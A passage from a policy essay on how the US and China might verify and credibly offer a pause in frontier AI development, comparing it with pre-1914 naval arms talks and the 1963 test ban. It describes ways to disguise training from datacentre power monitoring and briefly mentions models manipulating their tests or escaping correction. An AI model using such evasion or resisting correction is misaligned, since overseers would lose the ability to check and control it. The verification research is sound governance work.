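| Interviews and whistleblowers | Any violation that staff know about | Small, loyal teams | Limited, if questions stay narrow | Yes, with uncertain reliability |
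| National intelligence | Potentially any violation | Well-kept secrets | Whatever the agency can obtain | Yes, with uncertain reliability |

### Counting chips and finding data centres

Chips are easier to track than software because very few companies can make them. TSMC manufactures almost all of the most advanced ones, three companies supply the fast memory they need, and only the Dutch company ASML builds the machines that print their finest patterns. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) think inspectors could follow each new chip from the factory to a monitored data centre. If that failed, governments could halt production.

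Chips already in use are a bigger problem. The research group Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that owned them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. They use that as a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster.

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), Scher and Thiergart also prefer tracking chips to searching for secret buildings, since developers may learn to train a single model across many sites. Inspectors could immediately start visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras. Future chips might prove their location by how quickly they answered servers around the world, but anyone who extracted a chip's secret key could fake its answers. Governments might worry that a list of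 data centres would help an enemy choose targets, but Baker and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were despite a similar risk.

A data centre with 10,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that is unusual for a building of its size. In one test, software examining satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones in the sample. Koopmanschap and Barten explain that a site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or supermarket, and that 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. Data centres are also hard to identify from electricity records, because smelters and cryptocurrency mines use a lot of power day and night too.

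These estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out a state secretly building a facility with 10,000 to 100,000 chips. One suggested hiding place is the seabed, though *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) says it is unclear whether training frontier models there is feasible. The builder might also have to hire one of the few companies with experience of underwater data centres, whose employees could reveal the project.

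### Monitoring what the chips do

Chips could provide the most detailed evidence of how a data centre was using them. A chip with secure boot starts only if it has approved software, and that software could sign a record of every job. Another feature, confidential computing, would let inspectors run an agreed test on a model without seeing the model. Harack (2026) reports in *AI Verification* that OpenMined, a non-profit, has demonstrated such a test with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute. He considers the technology good enough to begin checking commercial models, but doubts that it would withstand a serious attempt by the United States or China to break it.

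Baker and colleagues give reasons for this doubt. Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in its own and AMD's versions of such security features. Replacing four million insecure AI chips could cost $120 billion. Each government might also suspect that the other had tampered with the chips during design or manufacture.

Harack suggests a neutral data centre that both countries would oversee. Each country's chips would produce cryptographic fingerprints of their data as they worked. The country would later bring the data to the neutral site, where software would confirm that it matched the fingerprints and then test whether the work had followed the rules. The inspecting country could also keep its test questions secret. Secrecy matters because a test for knowledge of biological weapons may contain dangerous information, and a developer who knew the questions could train a model to pass.

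With separate monitoring devices, inspectors would not need to trust the chips. They could attach the devices to existing equipment, although recording all the data that passes between chips would require new hardware. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes monitoring only the connection between a data centre and the outside world. It does not address undeclared data centres.

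Power meters would be even simpler. When many chips train a model together, they alternate about once a second between calculating and exchanging results, and the building's power use rises and falls in the same rhythm. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated an operator who claimed to be running existing models but was training a new one. Their software detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised training from five-minute samples, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent.

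They then tested eight ways to disguise the rhythm. The most effective was to drastically vary the amount of work in each step, which hid training in up to 73 per cent of the five-minute samples. Over a full day, the software still caught at least 87 per cent of these runs. In small experiments, the disguise also increased the compute needed to train a model to the same standard by 93 to 267 per cent.

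The results come from simulated power readings, and other work with a similar rhythm can also trigger the alarm. The false-alarm rate in the day-long test was 0.1 per cent, so inspectors who checked 1,000 innocent sites a day would get about one false alarm daily. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses measurements from a real Nvidia H200 chip, but Kimpson and colleagues explain that the signal is harder to detect at the level of a whole facility.

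### Records, evaluators and staff

Inspectors could also check a developer's account of how it trained a model. The developer would save copies of the model during training, and inspectors would repeat randomly chosen parts of the run to see whether they got similar results. If 5 per cent of the record was false and repeating a false part always exposed it, 60 random checks would have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one false part. Inspectors would also compare the chip time needed for the declared work with the total available, since a large gap might indicate a secret run.

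This would require the developer's code, data and models, so the two countries would need a data centre that both trusted to keep these secret. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, judge that governments cannot yet verify rules on data-centre computing, but could after about five years of serious effort. Their estimate holds even if methods improve quickly and developers become able to train models across scattered sites. Physical inspections are possible now, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that they take a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring.

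The embedded evaluators that Amodei proposed would work inside a company, much as some bank supervisors work alongside bank employees. They could watch how developers trained a model as well as test the finished one, and might notice a new method or project that could not be detected by measuring power use. But they could report only on a company that let them in, so evaluators at Anthropic could not tell China whether the US government had a secret project elsewhere.

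The inspectors' nationality would matter too. Beijing might not trust an American organisation such as METR to inspect Anthropic, and Anthropic would be unlikely to give Chinese officials the same access as an employee. Evaluators from other countries might be more acceptable to both sides if they reported only whether the company had kept to the agreed limits. This is an inference.

Interviews and whistleblower programmes need little new technology. Inspectors could meet employees regularly in person, offer rewards and accept anonymous reports. Frontier models have involved many people. Baker and colleagues count 287 listed contributors to GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. If each had an independent 1 per cent chance of reporting a violation in a given year, the chance of at least one report would be 94 per cent for a team of 287 but only 18 per cent for a team of 20. The 1 per cent figure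 is made up, but the comparison shows why this check would weaken if AI took over more research and governments could choose a small, loyal team for a secret project.

National intelligence agencies can look for violations without the other country's permission. They have often alerted the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear sites, to violations. To check on an AI pause, they could recruit someone inside a laboratory or intercept messages, as American codebreakers did during the Washington conference. But a government may be unable to prove an accusation without exposing its source, and other countries may suspect it of inventing the accusation.

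### Research, small runs and breakout

Algorithm research is probably the hardest activity to check, because researchers can test many ideas on a few chips and a useful discovery may fit in a short document. The research ban in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft agreement would therefore depend heavily on evaluators, staff and intelligence agencies.

Better algorithms would also gradually weaken any limit on compute. If they halved the compute needed for a given ability every year, that ability would need only an eighth as much after three years. Baker and colleagues conclude that governments probably cannot prevent violations indefinitely. Governments would have to use the time a limit gave them to prepare defences.

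How much a small hidden site matters depends on the limit. The proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would ban training runs above limits ranging from 10²⁴ operations, in the institute's draft, to 10²⁷. The table shows the estimated time a hidden cluster would take to reach three of these limits, assuming that an H100 can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and that training uses 40 per cent of that capacity.

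| Hidden H100s | 10²⁴ operations | 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁷ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 29 days | 9.5 months | 79 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 9.5 months |

Satellite images reliably reveal only sites with about 10,000 chips or more. A site with 10,000 chips could break the strictest limit in three days but would need eight years to break the loosest. A low limit keeps models weaker but is much harder to enforce.

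A violator could also divide a training run among many sites. Scher and Thiergart warn that several clusters of about 5,000 chips each might carry out a large run together. They suggest restricting the connections between groups of chips so that, for example, 128 chips could exchange data quickly with one another but only slowly with anything outside the group. The group could still run models that answer users' questions, but it could not efficiently join a larger training run.

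During a pause on training, a country could prepare for breakout without breaking any rule by buying chips, building power stations, collecting data and writing the code for its next model. On the same assumptions as in the table, a million H100s would reach 10²⁷ operations in 29 days. A country that abandoned a naval holiday would have needed two or three years to finish a battleship, or somewhat less if it had stockpiled guns and armour.

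An agreement could limit new chips and data centres as well as training. Inspectors could also require surplus chips to be switched off and check that they stayed off. But a country may want more chips to run existing models for its businesses and hospitals, so a large order would not prove that it planned to cheat. Tirpitz's early contracts were ambiguous in the same way, since he might have wanted the ships sooner or at a lower price.

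Baker and colleagues suggest responding to ambiguous evidence in stages. Inspectors would first ask for an explanation, then investigate, and then demand closer monitoring. If the evidence remained ambiguous, they could call for a temporary shutdown of the suspect cluster or for partial penalties.

### Is timely warning enough?

Muhammad Amir argues in *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t*, published by the Australian Institute of International Affairs, that a pause would fail because each country would have to slow down without knowing whether its rival had too. Inspectors can examine the machinery in a nuclear plant, he writes, but AI depends on data, algorithms, compute and talent spread across the world economy. He prefers restraints that would benefit a country whatever its rival did, such as human control over lethal force and crisis hotlines. Scher and Thiergart, who favour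 verification, accept part of this case, saying that the vast majority of the methods they describe need years of development.

The usual reply is that an agreement can work without perfect detection. In 1988, when the US Senate was considering a treaty on nuclear missiles, the American arms negotiator Paul Nitze described verification as effective if it revealed any militarily significant violation in time for the United States to respond and deny the other side the benefit. Put as a rule, an agreement is safe enough if

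time to detect + time to respond < time until the violation gives a serious advantage

The Admiralty reasoned in much the same way. It was not greatly alarmed by German factories while it believed Britain could start its ships later than Germany and still finish them first. By early 1909 it knew more about German orders but was no longer sure it could respond in time.

Inspectors are more likely to detect a violation the longer it lasts. Suppose their combined checks had a 20 per cent chance each month of revealing a secret training run. A one-month run would have an 80 per cent chance of escaping detection, but a ten-month run would have only an 11 per cent chance. This argument is therefore more convincing for a limit of 10²⁷ operations than for one of 10²⁴, which a hidden cluster could break within days. It is least convincing if recursive self-improvement could turn a short violation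 into a large lead.

Governments could check a crude pause with existing methods if they let inspectors in. Inspectors could count the chips in every large known data centre and watch operators switch off those used for training, while intelligence agencies searched for hidden sites. Koopmanschap and Barten regard a complete shutdown as a reliable last resort for known sites. But both countries would be unable to use those chips for permitted work, and the more advanced methods appeal mainly because they would avoid that loss.

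A country that discovered a violation would also need a way to respond, most obviously by resuming its own development. To do that, it would have to keep chips, researchers and plans ready. It would need the same things to break out of the agreement itself, so the agreement would have to set how much readiness each side could keep.

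## What would make an offer to pause AI believable?

Inspectors can start counting chips only after one government has made an offer that the other takes seriously. Anyone who offered China a pause in frontier AI would face many of the choices that Churchill faced. The lessons this section draws from his experience for AI are all inferences.

### Speaking in public or in private first

Churchill first made his offers in public, and his government never followed up through diplomats. A public offer is harder to abandon because opponents at home can quote it, but it is also harder for a foreign leader to accept without seeming to give in to a rival. A private offer avoids this problem, but either government can later deny that it was made.

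President John F. Kennedy combined the two in 1963. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had been discussing a ban on nuclear tests since 1958. An informal moratorium ended in September 1961, when the Soviet Union resumed testing and carried out 45 tests in two months. The United States was not ready to test in the atmosphere again until the following April.

In a speech on 10 June 1963, Kennedy (1963) announced that he, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev and the British prime minister Harold Macmillan had agreed to begin talks in Moscow on a nuclear test ban. He then declared that the United States would not test in the atmosphere "so long as other states do not do so". Negotiators initialled a treaty on 25 July. The next day Khrushchev praised the speech to the American negotiator Averell Harriman, according to the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note*. The treaty banned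 tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground, largely because underground tests were harder to detect.

Kennedy had several advantages over Churchill. He could order the suspension himself, and the Soviet Union had already agreed to talk. Germany would have had to go first in 1912, but the Soviet Union only had to continue refraining from atmospheric tests, which other countries could detect from far away.

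The United States gave up little by suspending atmospheric tests. Its last series had ended the previous November, and officials kept the option of further tests open. The U.S. State Department lists a meeting eight days after the speech where officials made decisions about overseas atmospheric tests. Kennedy did take a political risk. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that the Columbus Dispatch called the speech an "appeasement cue". But a president who only wanted good publicity could have made the same declaration, so by the theory of costly signals it was weak evidence of his intentions. It probably worked because the Moscow talks would soon test those intentions anyway. The Cuban missile crisis eight months earlier had also given both leaders a strong reason to agree.

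An American president could copy this sequence. Officials could use the new US–China dialogue on AI to agree privately to hold talks about the pace of development. As the talks opened, the president could announce a limited suspension that would last as long as China observed the same limit. A breach would be much harder to detect than an atmospheric test, so the suspension would have to cover something that outsiders could observe, such as very large training runs in known data centres.

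### Who can promise what

Churchill controlled the British building programme but could not negotiate for his government. Amodei controls only his own company's models, and the White House has left restraint to the companies. Its science adviser told them they were free to stop if they believed their products were dangerous, according to *Everyone in AI wants to be stopped, so why is nobody stopping* (2026). If Anthropic stopped, Beijing would learn nothing about what OpenAI, Google or the American government would do.

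The analysts at Fudan University noticed this gap in Anthropic's earlier proposal for a pause. The proposal required laboratories in several countries to stop at the same time and accept verification, so it could not work unless both the United States and China took part, and Anthropic cannot promise either country's participation.

A president could bind American companies by executive order, if the courts upheld it, but a successor could withdraw the order. A statute or treaty would last longer but take more time to pass. Kennedy treated his declaration as a stopgap, saying it was "no substitute for a formal binding treaty".

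### Anthropic's waiting period and pretraining delay

Churchill offered to hold back ships only if Germany did so first. Anthropic moved first on 30 November 2026, when Amodei announced two steps that did not depend on what any rival did.

The first is a waiting period. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research on making later models more capable. Amodei wants to prevent AI from building its successors without human intervention or understanding, but he does not want to ban the everyday help that models already give researchers. He thinks a waiting period is a promising way to separate the two. He proposed that legislation start with a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could lengthen substantially.

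The second step is a delay of at least six weeks in pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a very large body of data. Anthropic moved the start of its next run from November to January and will wait longer if Amodei is not satisfied with the company's progress on safety and security. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that no safety incident prompted the delay. Anthropic used the time to move staff to security and monitoring, and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

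*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) and *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimate how much time these steps would gain. Both use the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, so their estimates are not independent.

| | Anthropic's 14-day wait | Anthropic's pretraining delay | Wait proposed for law |
|---|---|---|---|
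| Length | 14 days for each new frontier model | At least six weeks, once | 60 to 90 days for each new frontier model |
| What can continue | Research using older models | Research and development | Research using older models |
| Delay to full automation of AI research (Lifland) | About 2 weeks | 2 to 3 days, for dangerous capabilities in general | About 2 months |
| Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | About 4 weeks | Not given | 3.5 to 5 months |
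| Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) | 37 days | Not given | 126 days, for a 60-day wait |

The 14-day wait applies to each new model, so it delays progress by more than 14 days in total. The delay is shorter than the sum of the waits because researchers keep working with the best older model, which is only slightly worse. Häggström ignored that effect and multiplied 14 days by six further generations of models to get 84 days, more than twice Gould and Bostock's estimate. The estimates also assume that Anthropic will maintain the wait for years if necessary, though Amodei has called it an experiment.

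Gould and Bostock estimate that even a legally required 60-day wait would gain only about a third of a year. That is well short of the extra year or two that Amodei wants for safety research.

### Are these costly signals?

A rival such as OpenAI would want to know whether a company that did not mean to slow down would have taken the same steps. The 14-day wait is a small enough sacrifice that such a company might have accepted it. The pretraining delay looks like a larger one, but Anthropic got better security from it, and outsiders cannot easily tell whether the run would have been ready in November.

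Investors did not seem alarmed. Anthropic had gone public earlier that month, and its shares had fallen below the offer price of $83 the week before the announcement. On the morning of 30 November they were up about 8 per cent, at $98.85. One morning's trading is weak evidence of the cause, but it gives no sign that investors expected the steps to be expensive. Customers may be more sensitive. *Anthropic, OpenAI ‘Pacing’ Spooks Some Startup Customers* (Hornstein) reported that the companies' earlier pledges to slow down had unsettled some start-ups that buy their models.

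The Straits Times also reports that Anthropic recently paused the general release of new frontier models. This may have cost it more than the other two steps, because it cannot sell a model it does not release. But Anthropic could keep improving its models internally, so a rival might suspect it of hiding its progress.

Amodei has a different explanation of how such steps could influence other companies. He calls it a "race to the top". When people join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He says those companies become much more interested in the practice after a few such conversations. By this reasoning, OpenAI might adopt a waiting period to attract staff, whether or not it thought Anthropic was sincere.

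Rivals would find a pause more convincing if they could check it. OpenAI paused training twice between July and late September, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a non-profit working on AI standards, told Fortune (2026) in early September that such temporary changes were a good first step. But he wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" rather than ad hoc decisions.

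annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, suggests how to make a waiting period checkable. The developer would send an auditor a hash, a short code calculated from the exact contents of the model, which would change if anyone altered the model. Staff could then use that version only for safety testing until the wait was over. The wait might begin at 10 days and rise to 90, and the auditor could allow earlier use in an emergency. The hash would show which model the developer had and when the wait began, but the auditor would still need access to the company's records to see whether anyone had used the model too soon. METR's evaluators might be able to do this at Anthropic.

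Amodei presents Anthropic's steps as a first attempt to follow the law he is proposing, and they might help persuade Congress that a waiting period is practical. The difference between 14 days and 60 to 90 suggests that Anthropic thinks a longer wait would put it at too great a disadvantage unless its competitors had to do the same. Häggström reads the difference this way and thinks it is indefensible. In his view, a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that, whatever its competitors do.

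Anthropic's steps give Beijing very little. If China is six months behind, a delay of two or three days reduces the American lead by less than 2 per cent. If all of Anthropic's competitors also stopped all development for six weeks, and China kept its present speed, the lead would shrink by almost a quarter, which Chinese officials would find much harder to dismiss. Anthropic also asked China for nothing in return, so its steps are not really an offer.

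### Commercial and regulatory motives

Some critics think Anthropic's warnings are a business strategy. Scientific American noted that an earlier Anthropic call for a pause came days after the company confidentially filed to go public, and soon after a funding round that valued it at almost $1 trillion. Sceptics thought Anthropic might want regulators to examine frontier AI closely while the company kept racing ahead. The computer scientist Mark Riedl wrote that the big AI companies were all joining the "'recursive self-improvement' hype train".

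Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, divides such suspicions into three: that the companies are advertising how powerful their products are, that they are distracting people from present harms, and that they want rules which only large companies can meet. He replies that many of the companies' leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies. Independent researchers are worried too. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, more than half gave at least a 10 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster.

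This is good evidence that the fears are real, but a company can sincerely fear AI and still choose the precautions that suit its business. Amodei's proposed law is better evidence about regulatory motives. According to Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Amodei wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas and does not want compliance to protect companies from lawsuits. A company that mainly wanted protection would probably have asked for the opposite on both points. Anthropic could still afford the required audits and evaluators more easily than a small competitor could.

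In a related criticism, *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026) says Anthropic is racing to build the most capable AI it thinks it can control and then plans to use its lead to pause for safety research. CA23 expects that lead to be less than a month. Amodei denies that the "race to the top" means building safe AI before others build unsafe AI.

According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, the writer Scott Alexander defends a version of that plan as a fallback but also supports a global pause. SURA stands for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, replies that racing ahead for safety is functionally almost the same as racing ahead to dominate. His point matters for any offer to China because Chinese officials can see the lead but cannot be sure what Americans intend to do with it.

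### Stopping first, for a limited time

Geoffrey Irving (2026) thinks the debate about unilateral pauses has focused on their least attractive form. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, he proposes that one frontier company stop its large training runs, and perhaps its smaller capability experiments, and invite others to do the same. The company would define the pause to suit its own teams, and later work with other companies and countries on a common definition. Staff would move to safety research or existing products. If nobody followed, the company would start training again.

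A pause like this would be a much bigger sacrifice than a 14-day wait, but the company could limit the loss. It comes close to meeting Kydd's test, because a company that only wanted to look responsible would be reluctant to stop its main research. It would be hard to decide when the pause had failed, because a competitor might say it was considering a pause, or stop one project and start another. Irving concedes that companies seldom act on such ambiguous evidence.

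Lifland proposes something similar for the whole country. The United States would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to "signal seriousness to China", and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China seemed determined to race regardless, American developers would resume as slowly as they could without losing. Under Lifland's plan, unlike Kennedy's, the United States would stop before the other side had agreed to talk. Stopping first would make the signal stronger, but an American president would find the pause harder to defend if talks never began.

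### Adding a threat

Churchill made his first offer in the same speech in which he threatened to build two ships for every one Germany added. The threat was at least conditional, as Germany could avoid the extra British ships by keeping to its existing naval law.

The pressure on China depends less clearly on what China does. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei supports three bills in his second essay that would tighten chip controls (MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security). Amodei does not offer to drop them if China agrees to slow down. If China expects the same restrictions whether it accepts or refuses, they give it no reason to accept, and some reason to think that the restrictions, rather than a pause, are the real policy.

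In his declaration, Kennedy made the milder threat that the United States might resume testing if another country did. An American pause could work the same way, with developers free to resume if China trained a model above the limit. This would protect the United States and punish China only for breaking the limit. Lifland would also consider ways to slow China down, but only after negotiations had failed.

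### Warning signs, brakes and end dates

Churchill named the year of the holiday in his offers, but he never defined the foreign developments that might release Britain from its first promise. Proposals for pacing AI are often vaguer. Leicht (2026) argues in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that nobody knows what pacing would involve, so opponents attack proposals nobody has made and supporters promise benefits that might not follow. He expects governments to try pacing anyway and worries that they will rush into a flawed version.

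Shlomit Wagman, a former chair of the risk group at the Financial Action Task Force, an international anti-money-laundering body, proposes in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (2026) that the two countries start by agreeing on which signs of approaching catastrophe would make both of them slow down. She argues that they can do this without agreeing on privacy, censorship or how fast AI should develop in general, because neither would benefit from losing control of its AI.

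Her possible warning signs include:

- a rapid increase in how much AI research AI systems do on their own;
- more sophisticated attempts by models to manipulate their tests;
- sharp progress towards dangerous biological or cyber abilities;
- unusual growth in the use of compute;
- development methods that make it much harder for people to see what AI systems are doing.

When the signs showed that a dangerous ability was approaching faster than safeguards could keep up, developers would slow or pause specified kinds of work before reaching it.

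The words "faster than safeguards can keep up" are open to the same kind of dispute as Churchill's conditions were. To be believable, the agreement would have to replace them with measurements. As a hypothetical example, once outside evaluators found that AI had tripled the speed of AI research, developers might have to wait 90 days before using a new model for that research. METR has attempted a measurement of this kind, and reported in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. But a developer that wanted to avoid the wait could try to influence the test or withhold evidence, so each country would need access to the other's results.

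The parties would also have to decide whose development slows. The United States would probably reach most warning signs first. If both countries then had to slow down, the effect would be close to a freeze. If only the country that reached the sign had to, the effect would be a common ceiling, which would suit Beijing better.

Wagman does not expect perfect verification. She wants cheating to be detectable and costly enough that each country would choose to comply without trusting the other. A simple calculation shows what this requires. Let p be the chance of catching a violation in time to prevent any benefit, G the gain from cheating successfully, and L the loss from getting caught. Cheating does not pay if

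p × L > (1 − p) × G, or p > G / (G + L)

To deter cheating, the chance of detection has to be above 50 per cent if the loss from being caught equals the gain from cheating undetected. If the loss is four times the gain, anything above 20 per cent is enough. If a government values winning the race at nine times any penalty, the chance has to be above 90 per cent. Wagman's approach therefore works best if the restrictions take effect early, before one violation could decide the race.

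The side that is behind may fear that a temporary freeze will become permanent, while the leader may fear that its rival will use a known end date to prepare a sudden restart. It makes sense for a domestic regulator to have the power to lengthen a waiting period, but China would be unlikely to accept an extension that only Americans could order. An international pause could instead end on a fixed date unless both governments renewed it.

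### Preparing for a refusal

When his offer was refused, Churchill repeated it and used the refusals at home to defend his naval budget. An American offer to pause AI might also be worth making even if China seemed likely to refuse. Exact terms would make it harder for Chinese officials to reply with general remarks about co-operation, and their objections might show what a better offer would need. Beijing could also return to the terms if it became more worried about its own models. Churchill had hoped to reach Germans outside the ruling classes, and an American offer would similarly give Chinese scientists and officials who already feared losing control of AI a definite proposal to discuss.

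If the offer were refused, the government could answer critics at home who said it had never tried. A public proposal might also make voters take the danger more seriously. Hornstein reports that the AI companies' pledges had this effect on people outside Silicon Valley and Washington.

An offer is less believable the more the side making it would gain from a refusal. Chinese officials could suspect that Washington wanted a refusal to justify tighter chip controls or faster development, and Lifland's plan to resume development and slow China down if talks fail could strengthen that suspicion. Repeated public offers might also turn a pause into an American cause, which a Chinese leader could not support without appearing weak. The British naval attaché in Berlin had a similar worry about repeating the naval offer in 1913.

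A government could reduce these problems by asking privately first and keeping any refusal private. It could also state beforehand how it would respond if China declined, and promise no new penalties for declining. Kennedy largely avoided them because his suspension of testing began without an answer from Moscow and would have continued as long as no other country tested. An American limit on very large training runs could begin in the same way, with a date for reviewing it. China could then follow the limit without announcing that it had accepted an American proposal, although Washington would still need some way to tell whether China was following it.

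## How far does the comparison between battleships and AI hold?

Churchill presented the naval holiday mainly as a way to save money, while an AI pause is meant to allow time to make AI safe. That difference affects how long a pause would need to last and what each side would gain from it. The comparisons below are inferences unless a source is named.

### What each pause would buy

A one-year pause in building battleships would have been worthwhile even if the race had resumed afterwards, because both treasuries would have had more money in the meantime, but a year without new AI models is useful only if researchers use the time well. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. Lifland and his colleagues think many years are necessary and the American lead is far too short to provide them, so the United States would probably need an agreement with China. The Machine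 Intelligence Research Institute's draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would postpone superintelligence, potentially for decades. If the longer estimates are right, a one-year pause like the one Churchill proposed would achieve little unless both countries kept renewing it.

The public would also lose more from a long AI pause than from a naval holiday. Few people outside the shipyards and arms factories would have missed a battleship, but Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. The draft agreement concedes that it would give up some of AI's benefits. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds that scholars tend not to call AI competition as a whole an arms race, because AI has so many uses besides weapons.

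### A danger that both sides share

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, name three dangers of racing: a country might be overtaken, the race might lead to war, or people might lose control of AI. The first two were familiar in 1912, but the third is new. Developers reward a model for what it does without knowing why it does it, so a model that behaves well in training may pursue other goals later. If it were much more capable than people, it might prevent them from correcting it. Rendall and colleagues consider this uncertain but serious enough to plan for.

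A government that feared its own AI would have a reason to slow down even if it did not trust its rival, which could make agreement easier. Grace (2026) argues in *AI as a Trojan horse race* that going fast is not clearly good even for a selfish competitor.

But if AI could become powerful enough to escape human control, a country that kept control of it might become very powerful too. Warning a leader about the danger could therefore make winning the race seem more important. Rendall and colleagues quote three American writers who fear that officials would accept a "double-digit risk of losing control" if the alternative was to fall behind.

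Developers may also disagree about what is safe, and one mistaken developer is enough to cause a catastrophe. If five developers each had a 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging a dangerous system to be safe, and their judgments were independent, the chance that at least one would go ahead would be 41 per cent.

Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026). In May 2026 he postponed an order on voluntary government reviews of new models, and Ferguson says the version Trump signed in June was weaker.

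Xi has said that AI must develop under human control, and the Qiushi essay went much further. But a government might insist on human control because it wants AI to obey the state, so the phrase alone does not show that Xi fears a catastrophe. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements of the new AI dialogue. Both describe an exchange of views on "risks and benefits" in almost identical words, and neither mentions loss of control. IFP, an American think tank, wants the two countries to use the dialogue to write joint guidelines for managing rapid growth in AI capabilities. An agreement to try would be better evidence of concern than anything the two governments have said so far.

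China is also less clearly racing than Germany was. Rendall and colleagues argue that China is not obviously trying to reach superintelligence first, and that the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race are largely absent. They warn that American talk of a race could start one. If they are right, China would give up less by promising not to build superintelligence than Germany would have by suspending its Navy Law. A limit on training runs would still affect China, because its companies are trying to build better models whatever their government's aim.

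### Steel and software

Fleets changed slowly, so Britain and Germany could both have stopped for a year and known roughly how their navies would compare at the end. New designs could still cause surprises, as the Dreadnought had shown, but a better ship took years to build, whereas an AI developer can often run better software on chips it already owns.

A pause on training could therefore end with a jump. Suppose that each country's compute doubled every six months during the pause, as in Gan's model, and that better methods halved the compute needed for a given ability each year. After two years, a developer would have 16 times as much compute and methods four times as efficient, so its next training run could be equivalent to one 64 times as large as any it could have managed before the pause. After a naval holiday, a country could at most have started the postponed ships along with the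 new ones, and finished them faster if it had stockpiled guns.

The draft agreement's restrictions on research would reduce the jump, but Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware. Navies had no similar way to keep reducing the steel a battleship needed until anyone could afford one.

AI software is also easier to steal than a battleship. A spy who stole the plans for a dreadnought still needed a shipyard to build it, but someone who stole a finished model could use it as soon as they had enough chips. A follower could therefore catch up suddenly during a pause without breaking any limit on training.

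### Could a short lead decide the race?

A year of shipbuilding would have changed the ratio between the British and German fleets by less than two per cent. Some people think a lead of months in AI could be decisive. *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay series Situational Awareness, argues that superintelligence will give its owner "a decisive economic and military advantage".

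The argument depends on recursive self-improvement. Once AI systems do most AI research, a country that is slightly ahead may pull away quickly, and its AI may also speed up the rest of science. Rendall and colleagues quote an estimate that a century of technological progress is likely to be compressed into a decade if developers keep scaling up AI without agreeing to slow down. At that pace, a six-month lead would be worth five years of ordinary progress. The leading country might use this advantage to find its rival's nuclear submarines and mobile missile launchers, or to build an impenetrable missile defence, either of which would leave the rival with no way to deter an attack.

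Fearon, who wrote about costly signals, rejects the last part of this argument in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). He argues that a country could protect its nuclear weapons with decoys, unpredictable movements, control systems cut off from outside networks and other means of delivery. An attacker could not rehearse destroying all the weapons at once, and would risk annihilation if it failed. So even a country with a huge economic and conventional military advantage could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival.

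Other critics doubt that the lead would last. A commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, predicts that Chinese laboratories would follow closely if American ones achieved superintelligence, and notes that the United States lost its monopoly on the atomic bomb. According to *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, a country with a one-year lead could sabotage its rival's AI programme, threaten air strikes, share the technology, or enjoy a year of rapid growth while the rival caught up. The essay says supporters of racing have probably not chosen any of these. *Counter considerations on AI arms races* adds that a country could win a race and still be worse off than if nobody had raced.

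If Amodei is right that AI has been speeding up its own development since the summer of 2026, the first step in the argument for a decisive lead is more plausible than when Fearon wrote. The later steps remain much more doubtful. The leader would have to turn better software into working weapons before its rival caught up, and then be willing to use them against a nuclear power. Fearon gives good reasons to think it would not dare. His argument offers less reassurance that a country would not use its lead to dominate the world economy over several years without attacking anyone.

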